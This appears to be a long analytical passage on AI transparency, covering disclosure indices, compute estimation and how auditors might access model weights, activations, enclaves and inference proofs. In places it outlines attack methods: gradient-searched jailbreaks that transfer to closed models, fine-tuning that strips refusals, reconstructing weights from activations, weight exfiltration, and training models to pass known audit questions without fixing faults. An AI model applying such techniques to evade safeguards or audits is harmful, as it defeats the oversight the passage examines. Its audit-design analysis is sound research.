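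Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can help a little, because an attacker has to work out how a system operates before looking for flaws. They object to relying on it as the main defence. Someone can still find the flaws, the owner may overestimate how secure the system is, and outside experts who might have reported a problem can't examine it.

This is a good argument against hiding how a model's safeguards work, because safeguards that fail as soon as someone learns how OpenAI trained them were weak to begin with. It is less convincing as an argument against hiding how to build the model. Sutskever feared that other people would make equally powerful systems. The usual remedy in security is to repair a flaw after a researcher reports it, but there is nothing to repair when a stranger follows a published training method. Secrecy might delay that stranger, which could be valuable even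 if it is not a lasting defence.

Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the developer in private and publish it after a delay that leaves time for a fix. AI companies could similarly show training details to independent reviewers first, then publish whatever the reviewers considered harmless. OpenAI's plan to consult third parties resembled the first of these steps.

### Open weights with closed data

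Meta's Llama 2 report disclosed methods and compute but not the sources of the training data, so openness could no longer be treated as a single scale with GPT-4 near the closed end. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and use them commercially. The report described in detail how Meta turned the base model into a chatbot, and it gave the processor-hours for every version. But in the table comparing the two generations, the entry for LLaMA's training data refers readers to the earlier paper, which lists seven sources, while the entry for Llama 2 mentions only "publicly available online data".

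Touvron and colleagues reported that the data included nothing from Meta's own products, that Meta had tried to remove sites that held a lot of personal information, and that it had used the most factual sources more heavily. They did not name those sources, and their description of the data gave no reason for leaving the names out.

Competition explains the missing details about Llama 2's training data less easily than it explains the secrecy around GPT-4. Meta presented the release as a way to save other companies from paying for the same training again, which is the kind of copying OpenAI wanted to prevent. Meta may still have had a commercial reason to withhold the details, since a rival with the weights can run or adapt Llama 2 but would need the data, or something as good, to train a successor from scratch. Copyright explains the omission at least as well, and outsiders cannot tell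 how much each reason contributed.

The release gave researchers white-box access to Llama 2, but no one outside Meta could search its training text or retrain the model with one source removed to see what difference it made.

### Models with full documentation

Some developers did disclose their data sources. The international research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM in 2022 with an account of the data used to train it. The model has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues named BLOOM as one of the exceptions to the general vagueness about data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, 60% for data disclosure, compared with 40% for Llama 2 and 20% each for GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

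Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, went further in 2023. Its models range in size up to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public text in the same order. EleutherAI also released copies of each model saved at 154 points during training. Researchers can look up when a particular sentence first appeared in a model's training and test whether the model could reproduce it afterwards. The Allen Institute for AI followed in 2024 with OLMo, releasing the weights, training data, code and intermediate copies.

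These projects show that full documentation is possible, but none of their makers depended on selling access to the model, so they don't show that a commercial developer could do the same without losing business. The LLaMA paper also noted that none of the well-documented models available by early 2023 could compete with the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. That probably had more to do with money and computing power than with openness, but it meant that the best-documented models were not the ones most people used. Documentation doesn't remove the copyright problem either. Anyone could check that Pythia's training text included Books3.

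The division that appeared in 2023 has largely lasted. In 2026, reports on closed flagship models tend to describe tests and safeguards at length and in detail, describe training data only in general terms, and omit parameter counts and exact compute. Reports on open-weight models usually give the size and architecture but seldom a full list of data sources. Some developers now also hide their models' reasoning traces from users.

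## Scoring and estimating what developers do not disclose, 2023 to 2026

A fixed list of questions makes it easier to compare a dozen or more developers that each publish in their own format. Since October 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored developers against such a list, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4.) Other outsiders have tried to estimate missing figures, especially training compute. In December 2026 an Anthropic executive gave them a rare chance to check their estimates.

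### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about the company and its flagship model. A company's score is the number of questions it answers adequately in public. The 34 "upstream" questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how the company distributes it and how people use it.

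One upstream question is whether the company discloses the compute used in the final training run. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs gave a figure, 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2025 it gave none, so it could not earn the point. Two members of the index team score every answer separately, then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 answers. A point shows that the company published the kind of information required, but not that the information is correct, which outsiders often cannot check.

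The team has changed how it gathers evidence. In 2023 it searched for what ten companies had already published and let them contest their scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same questions, but the team asked them to write reports with the answers. In 2025 it contacted 23 developers and received seven reports. It then compiled reports for six more companies that it considered important, with help from an AI agent that searched the same public sources. All 13 companies could respond to a draft, and their responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports, so readers can look up individual answers.

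A company could also earn a point in 2025 by saying it lacked the information and naming whoever had it. If a contract prohibited disclosure, the team generally awarded the point as long as the company was clear about the contract. This is fair to a company that can't answer, but it also means a company can earn a transparency point for information it keeps confidential. IBM and Writer, which sell to other businesses, said they lacked data on how their customers used the models. That probably helped them score 80% and 100% on the questions about usage.

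### Did developers become more secretive?

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven developers, and the index team for the other six |

The average rose in 2024 largely because the team asked companies for information. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. Companies that publish information within months because academics asked for it were probably not guarding it closely, which weakens the idea that they had been withholding valuable secrets. They may have seen no reason to release it before.

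The team announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The average score had fallen by 17 points, but the two editions used different questions. The team kept nine indicators unchanged, altered 36 and added 55. It aimed to set a higher standard overall, and many questions became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Some questions became easier, such as those that now asked only for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

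The set of companies scored had also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. Five developers from the 2024 edition were missing from the 2025 one.

Comparing the same companies across years is a fairer test. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* website lists nine that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. IBM's score rose significantly to 95 and Writer's to 72, while the other seven companies' scores fell. AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten points and finished on 66. Wan and colleagues give the exact changes for the remaining six.

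| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | The index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | The index team |

AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have appeared in all three editions. All six companies' scores fell between 2024 and 2025, by about ten points on average, and Meta accounts for around half of the combined drop. The other five fell by an average of six or seven points, which harder questions could easily explain.

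Harder questions don't easily explain Meta's result, because Amazon faced the same questions, also wrote its own report, and lost only two points. Meta went from the highest score of the six in 2023 to the lowest in 2025. Mistral, a French developer, fell even further, but it wrote its own report in 2024 and not in 2025, so it may have lost points it could have kept by answering. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report and lost only five points, which suggests that the missing report doesn't fully explain Mistral's drop.

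Developers also became less willing to take part, and this comparison does not depend on the questions or the scoring. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the team contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Wan and colleagues mention three reasons, each from a different company, and none was a claim to a trade secret. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said it was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

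The scores therefore support a real decline in disclosure at Meta, a probable one at Mistral and perhaps a smaller one at OpenAI. They don't show that disclosure across the industry fell by 17 points in a year and a half.

The team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, although *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Wan and colleagues that year. The latest scores are therefore for models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

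### Training data, compute and access to the model

An overall score hides large differences between subjects. A company can describe its rules for users at length and disclose nothing about its training data.

| Company | Weights | Acquiring data | Properties of the data | Compute | Information about the model | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
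| Writer | Closed | 58% | 40% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% | 50% |
| Meta | Open | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% | 50% |
| Google | Closed | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% | 40% |

The companies did worst on the properties of their training data. Five questions cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider can examine it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate it. Eight of the 13 companies earned none of these points, including AI21 Labs, which scored 92% on disclosing how it acquired its data. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although journalists had widely reported licensing deals at other companies. No company published how much its training data overlapped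 with the tests it used to advertise its model, though OpenAI had described such a check for GPT-4.

Nine companies named the supplier of their computing power, but seven of them used their own data centres, so the disclosure revealed little. Only IBM and Writer earned every compute point, including the one for the amount used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most. IBM also put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and Writer at $7–8 million. IBM spent only $2 million of its $10 million on the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and twice as much on processing data. A developer that disclosed only the compute for its final run would therefore leave out much of the expense.

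The access score has little to do with model internals. Its four questions ask whether the company releases the weights, offers researchers free credits, discloses whether it gives some outsiders special access, and names the technical standards through which the model works with other software. Alibaba publishes Qwen 3's weights and Anthropic does not publish Claude 4's, yet both scored 50%, because Anthropic earned a point for research credits that Alibaba did not. Releasing the weights, which exposes all of a model's internals, earns one point out of a hundred. This is defensible in an index that measures public information about companies, but for a reader who wants to know whether outsiders can study a model's activations, the answer to the question about weights is useful and the total is not.

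The five open-weight developers averaged 50 in 2025, against 35 for the eight closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. The three best-known open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, below the closed group's average. Open developers also gain some of their advantage automatically, because the weights reveal a model's size and architecture. All five scored at least 75% for information about the model, while six of the eight closed developers scored zero. On training data, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed little more than the closed developers.

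### Whether secrecy is commercially necessary

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, which cover the kind of information that other developers say they must protect. IBM is a large company that makes money from AI, so it should have been among the last to disclose this information if doing so would ruin a developer's business.

IBM, however, competes in a different market. It advertises its Granite models to companies that want assurance against pirated training data and biased outputs, so its openness is partly a selling point. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that a business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, and can use detailed documentation in ways that an individual using a chatbot can't. IBM also has less to lose from disclosure, because a rival that copied the recipe for a $10 million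 model would not have caught up with OpenAI.

I think that reply is right about the recipe, but it explains the scores less well. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39, and the company that declined to take part because it sold to businesses drew the opposite conclusion from IBM about what its customers needed. Writer is a better counterexample than IBM because it keeps its weights closed and sells access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet it published its compute and costs. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned some despite presumably having more valuable methods to protect.

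The reply also treats all the withheld information as equally useful to a rival. OpenAI could reasonably worry about publishing the exact mixture of its training data, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing how many exam questions that data contained or how much water the data centres used. Copyright suits give developers a separate reason to hide their sources. IBM's score puts the burden on OpenAI to explain which disclosures would harm its business, though it does not prove that none would.

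### Estimating undisclosed compute

Outsiders can sometimes calculate compute that a developer has not disclosed. The arithmetic that Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3 amounts to a general formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, the result is about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Open-weight developers often publish enough information for readers to estimate training compute. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned no point in 2025 for disclosing the compute of their final training run, but they published the size of their training data and their model weights, which reveal the parameter count. Readers can use the data size and parameter count to get a fair estimate of the compute for the main stage of training.

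Outsiders have to estimate both the parameter count and the number of training tokens of a closed model. The token count was easier to guess in 2020 and 2021. According to *Scaling Laws*, an online guide to the subject, large models of that period ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but their developers trained all of them on roughly 300 billion tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should be using much more text for a model of a given size. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while the largest LLaMA model had about 21 and the smallest Llama 2 model nearly 290. Because this ratio now varies so much, even a leaked parameter count would be little help in estimating the number of tokens.

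Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. For these models, N in the formula should count only those weights, called active parameters.

Suppose an analyst's best guess is that a closed model has 1 trillion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and that each figure could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

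| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | N ÷ 3 | D ÷ 3 | 6ND ÷ 9 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Best guess | N | D | 6ND = 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Highest | 3N | 3D | 6ND × 9 = 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is 81 times the lowest. Laws that apply only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations could cover this model or miss it.

The 81-fold range is a worst case, since both guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction by the full amount. If the errors are independent, and each guess is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3^√2, or 4.7, each way, which is still a 22-fold range.

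Analysts can also estimate training compute from its cost. After the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic told him that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, as Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. One of Nvidia's H100 processors can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or twice that in a less precise number format. If Anthropic spent $40 million at $4 per processor-hour, used the more precise format and kept the processors 30% busy, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it spent $80 million at $2 an hour, used the less precise format and kept the processors 50% busy, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶. The second figure exceeds the limit Anthropic gave, so at least one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong, and the limit was more informative than the price.

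### Anthropic's statement about Claude

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a similar ceiling in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He also published a chart of how well Anthropic's models predicted text after pre-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart the month before, as part of a proposal for developers to limit how fast their models improve.

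Anthropic and OpenAI had both scored zero on compute a year earlier. Anthropic had also begun to report how it divides its compute between different kinds of work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of the nine compute indicators covers very similar information.

AI developers usually withhold training compute figures for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that publishing the company's figures would hurt it competitively, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret. Publishing a ceiling, here 10²⁶ FLOPs for most of the year's Claude models, probably does less harm than publishing exact figures. Rivals learn that Anthropic trains its models with less compute than they had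 assumed, which may spur them on, but they don't learn how.

The statement also shows how an estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of AI models, commented on it on the forum LessWrong, in a thread started by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is what the formula gives for the 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter he had assumed. After the disclosure he thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter more likely, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵. His first guess was about 1.4 times the new one for parameters and 2.9 times for total tokens. These modest differences multiply, so his first estimate of operations was about four times the second. The new figures are still guesses, adjusted to fit under Anthropic's ceiling.

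Errors like this affect more than one company's reputation for efficiency. Researchers often treat a model's effective compute, E, as the product of the actual compute and the efficiency of the training methods, A:

E = A × C

If an analyst infers E from a model's performance and overestimates C by a factor of four, the estimate of A will be four times too low. The analyst will then credit bigger computers with progress that came from better methods. McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from methods, and that capabilities could therefore advance quickly even if training runs did not grow much.

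Proposals for controlling AI have relied on the same estimates. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers could safely publish better training methods because every data centre large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If a leading model needs several times less compute than its critics and regulators thought, many more data centres, including smaller ones, would need monitoring. Another commenter thought covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes. Nesov was less alarmed, because the most dangerous abilities might still require the largest models.

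Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's claim covered only "most" of its models. Its largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the outside estimates for those may have been about right. The claim applies only to Anthropic, and outsiders have no records to check it against. A company also has some interest in seeming efficient, but it would be odd for Anthropic to invent a figure that weakens the case for compute thresholds it had supported. McCandlish also proposed lowering the threshold tenfold, which he expected to cover more of Anthropic's own models.

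## The dispute over auditors' access to weights and activations, from 2024

Judging whether a model is safe to release requires examining the model itself, not just estimating how much computing power went into it. Since 2024, researchers and developers have argued about how much of a model an outside auditor needs to see. The argument is mostly about showing weights and activations to an auditor in confidence, which need not end their trade secret protection, rather than publishing them.

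In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors deeper access to models. Known outside audits of leading closed models had until then relied mainly on black-box access, sometimes with a little documentation such as a model card. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors could scrutinise a model far more closely with white-box or outside-the-box access, and that every audit should state what access the auditor had.

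### What access to the internals adds

An auditor with black-box access has to choose from a practically unlimited number of inputs, so the findings depend on what the auditor thought to try. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match the process that produced their answers.

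With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently. Gradients show which changes to an input would make a bad answer more likely, so a program can look for such inputs instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues report that researchers used this method on open-weight models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then found that the attacks also worked on those closed models.

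This evidence supports both sides of the dispute. The inputs often looked like gibberish, and a person would have been very unlikely to think of them. But the researchers did not need GPT-4's weights, and an auditor could use an open-weight model for the same purpose. Direct access to the weights would presumably reveal more, since an attack designed on one model can miss a weakness that exists only in another.

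Activations offer a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to what conservative or liberal users want to hear. Black-box tests can find examples, but failing to find any proves little. An auditor with access to the activations can train a small program called a classifier to predict from them whether the user had mentioned being conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the activations probably don't contain information about the user's politics, so the model probably isn't adapting its answers to them.

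Neither result would be conclusive. A classifier that succeeds shows that the model has the information but not that the model uses it, and a classifier that fails may be too weak. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect and that analyzing a large model thoroughly was still an open problem.

White-box access also allows fine-tuning. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the ability to carry them out often remains, and further training on a small number of examples can undo the refusals. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore estimate what it might do after a theft or a leak. This matters most for open-weight models and for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service.

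### What documents and data add

Some faults are easier to find in a company's records than in its model. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse that earlier checks had missed. Auditors can also examine training data for signs that someone planted material there to corrupt the model.

The developer's records also save the auditor time. The developer may have spent weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model, and an auditor who has to find them from scratch will probably fine-tune it less well. Internal test results let the auditor look for new problems instead of repeating the developer's tests. These results also show what the developer knew and what it did about it, which matters if someone later has to decide who was at fault.

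Casper and colleagues drew their evidence from many separate studies, a large share of them on open models, and did not run the same audit at different levels of access. More access almost certainly permits more kinds of test, because an auditor with the weights can do everything a black-box auditor can. It is much less clear how many more serious faults a real audit would find with that access.

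### Black-box access as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published in October 2024, Sarah Cen of Stanford and Rohan Alur of MIT argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that any further access depends on what the audit is meant to establish.

They see several advantages in black-box testing besides protecting secrets. An auditor can be certain that a bad answer came from the system, whereas a suspicious passage in the training data may have had no effect on it. The same test works on models of different designs and stays valid when the developer changes the training method. It is also cheap enough to repeat, and the auditor can run it before release on situations that have not yet arisen.

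Black-box access is plainly enough for some questions. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, which tests whether a tool's results differ between groups of people. An auditor can do that with inputs and outputs alone. Cen and Alur accept that an auditor with only black-box access cannot tell what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. They suggest filling some of these gaps with related open models or with the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. They doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training process, because an audit that has to cover many systems can't be tailored to each one.

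One approach to deciding how much access is justified treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the model complies with a rule, and asks how much evidence would overturn it. As in a trial, the choice of presumption determines who carries the burden of proof.

Suppose a rule allows a model to give dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations. If regulators presume that a model breaks the rule, the developer has to prove otherwise. A model that fails at exactly the limit gets through n random conversations without a failure with probability

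(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 30,000, so the developer needs roughly that many conversations without a failure. If regulators instead presume compliance, the auditor has to find the failures. A model that breaks the rule at twice the permitted rate would still complete a test of 1,000 conversations without failing about 82% of the time.

Neither calculation requires the weights, but both depend on the test conversations resembling the ones people will have. The argument for white-box access is strongest when a rare phrase triggers the failure and nobody tries it in testing, because 30,000 conversations without a failure then provide no reassurance.

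The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that the right level of access depends on how much scrutiny an audit needs, and Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient. In practice, they disagree about who has to justify access beyond black-box. An auditor who must show a need for the weights before seeing them may be unable to, because the evidence could be in the weights. Martell Chubbs had the same difficulty with TrueAllele's source code.

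### Theft of weights and what auditors remember

Developers have good reason to guard weights more closely than almost any document, because a thief can use stolen weights at once but would still have to pay for a training run after stealing a technical description. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost on the order of tens of millions of dollars to train, and developers and governments increasingly treat securing the weights as a matter of national security and a way to prevent misuse. Some companies may therefore restrict access to the weights even among their own staff.

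Weights are hard to move because they are so large. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain in *Defending against model weight exfiltration* that Anthropic has capped how much data can leave its systems. The cap still has to let the company's models' ordinary answers out, and a service can produce about a terabyte of text a day. If a model's weights took up 3 terabytes, a thief who could disguise them as 1% of that text would need 300 days to get them out. Such a limit would not protect a copy on an auditor's laptop or hard drive.

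Auditors' knowledge is harder to control, because an auditor who examines one developer's model in March may examine a rival's in June and can't forget the first company's methods. Casper and colleagues answer that developers' employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. They point to financial auditing, where firms train their staff in confidentiality, contracts set out what each auditor may do with a client's information, and American law restricts conflicts of interest.

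This is a fair reply to the claim that auditors are a uniquely dangerous kind of insider, but it is less reassuring about the overall risk, because auditors would have access in addition to employees. An audit firm that has worked for several developers also knows things that few employees of any one developer know. Casper and colleagues concede that, without new laws, developers may not be able to give auditors the same incentives to protect confidential information as they give their own staff.

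The terms on which outsiders might get deeper access are still unsettled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on the views of 39 experts, including some from leading developers. One of the three workshops for the paper, in late 2025, was about how to define third-party evaluation.

### Research interfaces and on-site examination

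An auditor can study a model's activations without taking a copy of its weights. In 2022, Toby Shevlane described the general idea as structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and lets outsiders use it in controlled ways. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what researchers would need from structured access.

An auditor using a research interface writes an instruction, such as a request to record certain activations while the model answers a question, and the developer's server carries it out and returns the result. OpenAI already offered a limited version to customers, who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 without receiving its weights. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and dataset, develop their tests on those, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones.

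The results can give away more than they appear to. Much of a neural network consists of multiplying activations by weights and adding up the products. Take a unit with two inputs and two secret weights, a and b. If an auditor sees inputs of 1 and 2 produce 8, and inputs of 3 and 1 produce 9, then

a + 2b = 8
3a + b = 9

and the weights must be 2 and 3. A real layer has thousands of inputs, but someone who can see enough of the numbers going in and coming out can solve for its weights in the same way. Sharing a small subset of the weights may be safer than sharing a large volume of activations.

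An interface that releases raw activations without limit does not protect the weights. The developer can instead return summaries, such as a classifier's accuracy, or refuse requests that look like attempts to reconstruct the weights. An auditor may suspect that the developer refused for another reason, so Casper and colleagues propose that someone rule on objections to particular requests.

On-site examination avoids most of these limits. The auditor works on the developer's premises, on machines that block data from leaving, and can use the weights freely. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site examination costs more, and it cannot stop auditors from remembering what they saw. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has since done some of its work inside companies.

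Under either arrangement, the developer can usually see what the auditor is testing. A government testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon may not want the company to see its questions.

### Secure enclaves

The *Confidential Inference Paper* on Anthropic's website explains that a computer can't run a model without full access to its weights, the input and the output. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of the computer, keeps this data private by encrypting it in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The model can answer an auditor's questions inside the enclave without revealing its weights to the auditor or the questions to the developer.

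OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that builds software for using private data, had tried related methods on social media companies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers studied how the video platform Dailymotion affected its users without seeing the underlying viewing data. OpenMined then worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, on a test of a language model in about late 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

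1. Anthropic and the institute each put their material on their own server, along with a fake version that had the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test using only the fake versions, then submitted the code with rules about what could go in and who could see the results.
3. Both organisations read the code and signed it. They could also check that the enclave was genuine and was running the software they had agreed on.
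4. The servers sent the real material to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the code, returned the results to the researcher and shut down, deleting what remained.

The organisations used GPT-2, which had been public for years, in place of a Claude model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions, so no real secrets were at risk. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

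That delay matters little for an exam with fixed questions, but it matters more for research on activations, where each result suggests what to examine next. A researcher who needed a hundred successive approvals would spend about 45 hours on them at the pilot's pace, and the developer could refuse any of them. The software did not restrict the kind of code a researcher could propose, so an enclave can in principle run a study of activations, but in the pilot it only ran the model and returned its answers.

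The pilot also left the model's architecture fully visible to the researcher. Trask and colleagues were working on a way to hide it, and warned that in a larger system the timing of signals between processors might reveal something about the model.

Google tried the method on a commercial model in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model, one of Google's smaller models, in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. The partners included OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the questions came from unpublished sets belonging to the Singapore institute and MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks.

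Here confidentiality improved the evidence, because a developer that never sees the questions can't train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. But a double-blind exam is still black-box testing, so the evaluators learned how a model scored but not why it scored that way.

An enclave can also help users verify that the model answering their questions is the one that passed an audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside an enclave and publishing the signed result in a public registry. The researchers built a prototype and tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the United States, the standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that would protect both developers' models and evaluators' data.

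Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, said that enclaves also give limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically tamper with the machine. Current versions were not generally practical for running the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

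### Proofs that a stated model produced an output

Suppose an auditor has approved a model, and the developer later replaces it with a cheaper one under the same name. The auditor could detect this by asking for proof that an answer came from the approved weights. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of those weights, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single weight. It then has to show that a model with that fingerprint produced the answer.

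A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines such a proof as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The auditor does not have to trust a chip maker, but producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considered the method still too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of weights. Researchers at the AViD workshop were more hopeful and thought real-time proofs for leading models could arrive in the coming years.

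Faster methods check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) tested a method based on sampling on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and cut the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The paper also describes a method for two competing servers that disagree about an answer. In schemes of this kind, a referee compares the servers' results from halfway through the calculation. If those match, the disagreement must lie in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first. Repeating this narrows the dispute to one step that the referee can check. A calculation with a trillion steps needs about 40 rounds, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion.

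Another approach is to run the same input again and compare the answers. They may not match, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics processor can give a slightly different total, which may change the next word. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that works around this problem.

Anthropic adopted the goal of "provable inference" in 2026 as one of two ambitious security projects. In an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reported building a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun to sign all the text its models exchange internally, which had caught one rare and harmless error. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks "provable" suggests a narrower method than the project needs.

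So far this does more to protect Anthropic than to inform outsiders. The company wants to know that no intruder, employee or AI model has tampered with its systems, and it has not described how an outsider could run the check. The method could become useful to auditors if Anthropic let them verify the signatures, and the company's own interest in detecting tampering gives it a reason to keep developing it.

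Even a perfect proof of which model ran would not show that the model is safe, whatever method produced the proof. Bicakci points out that when an agency uses an enclave to score grant applications, a valid certificate shows that the agency used the stated model on the unaltered application, but does not show that the score was fair.

| Arrangement | Can an auditor study activations? | What it can still reveal | Who has to trust whom |
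|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Yes, within the limits the developer sets | Results that could help someone reconstruct the weights | The auditor trusts the developer to run the real model |
| On-site examination | Yes, freely | Methods and know-how that the auditor remembers | The developer trusts the auditor |
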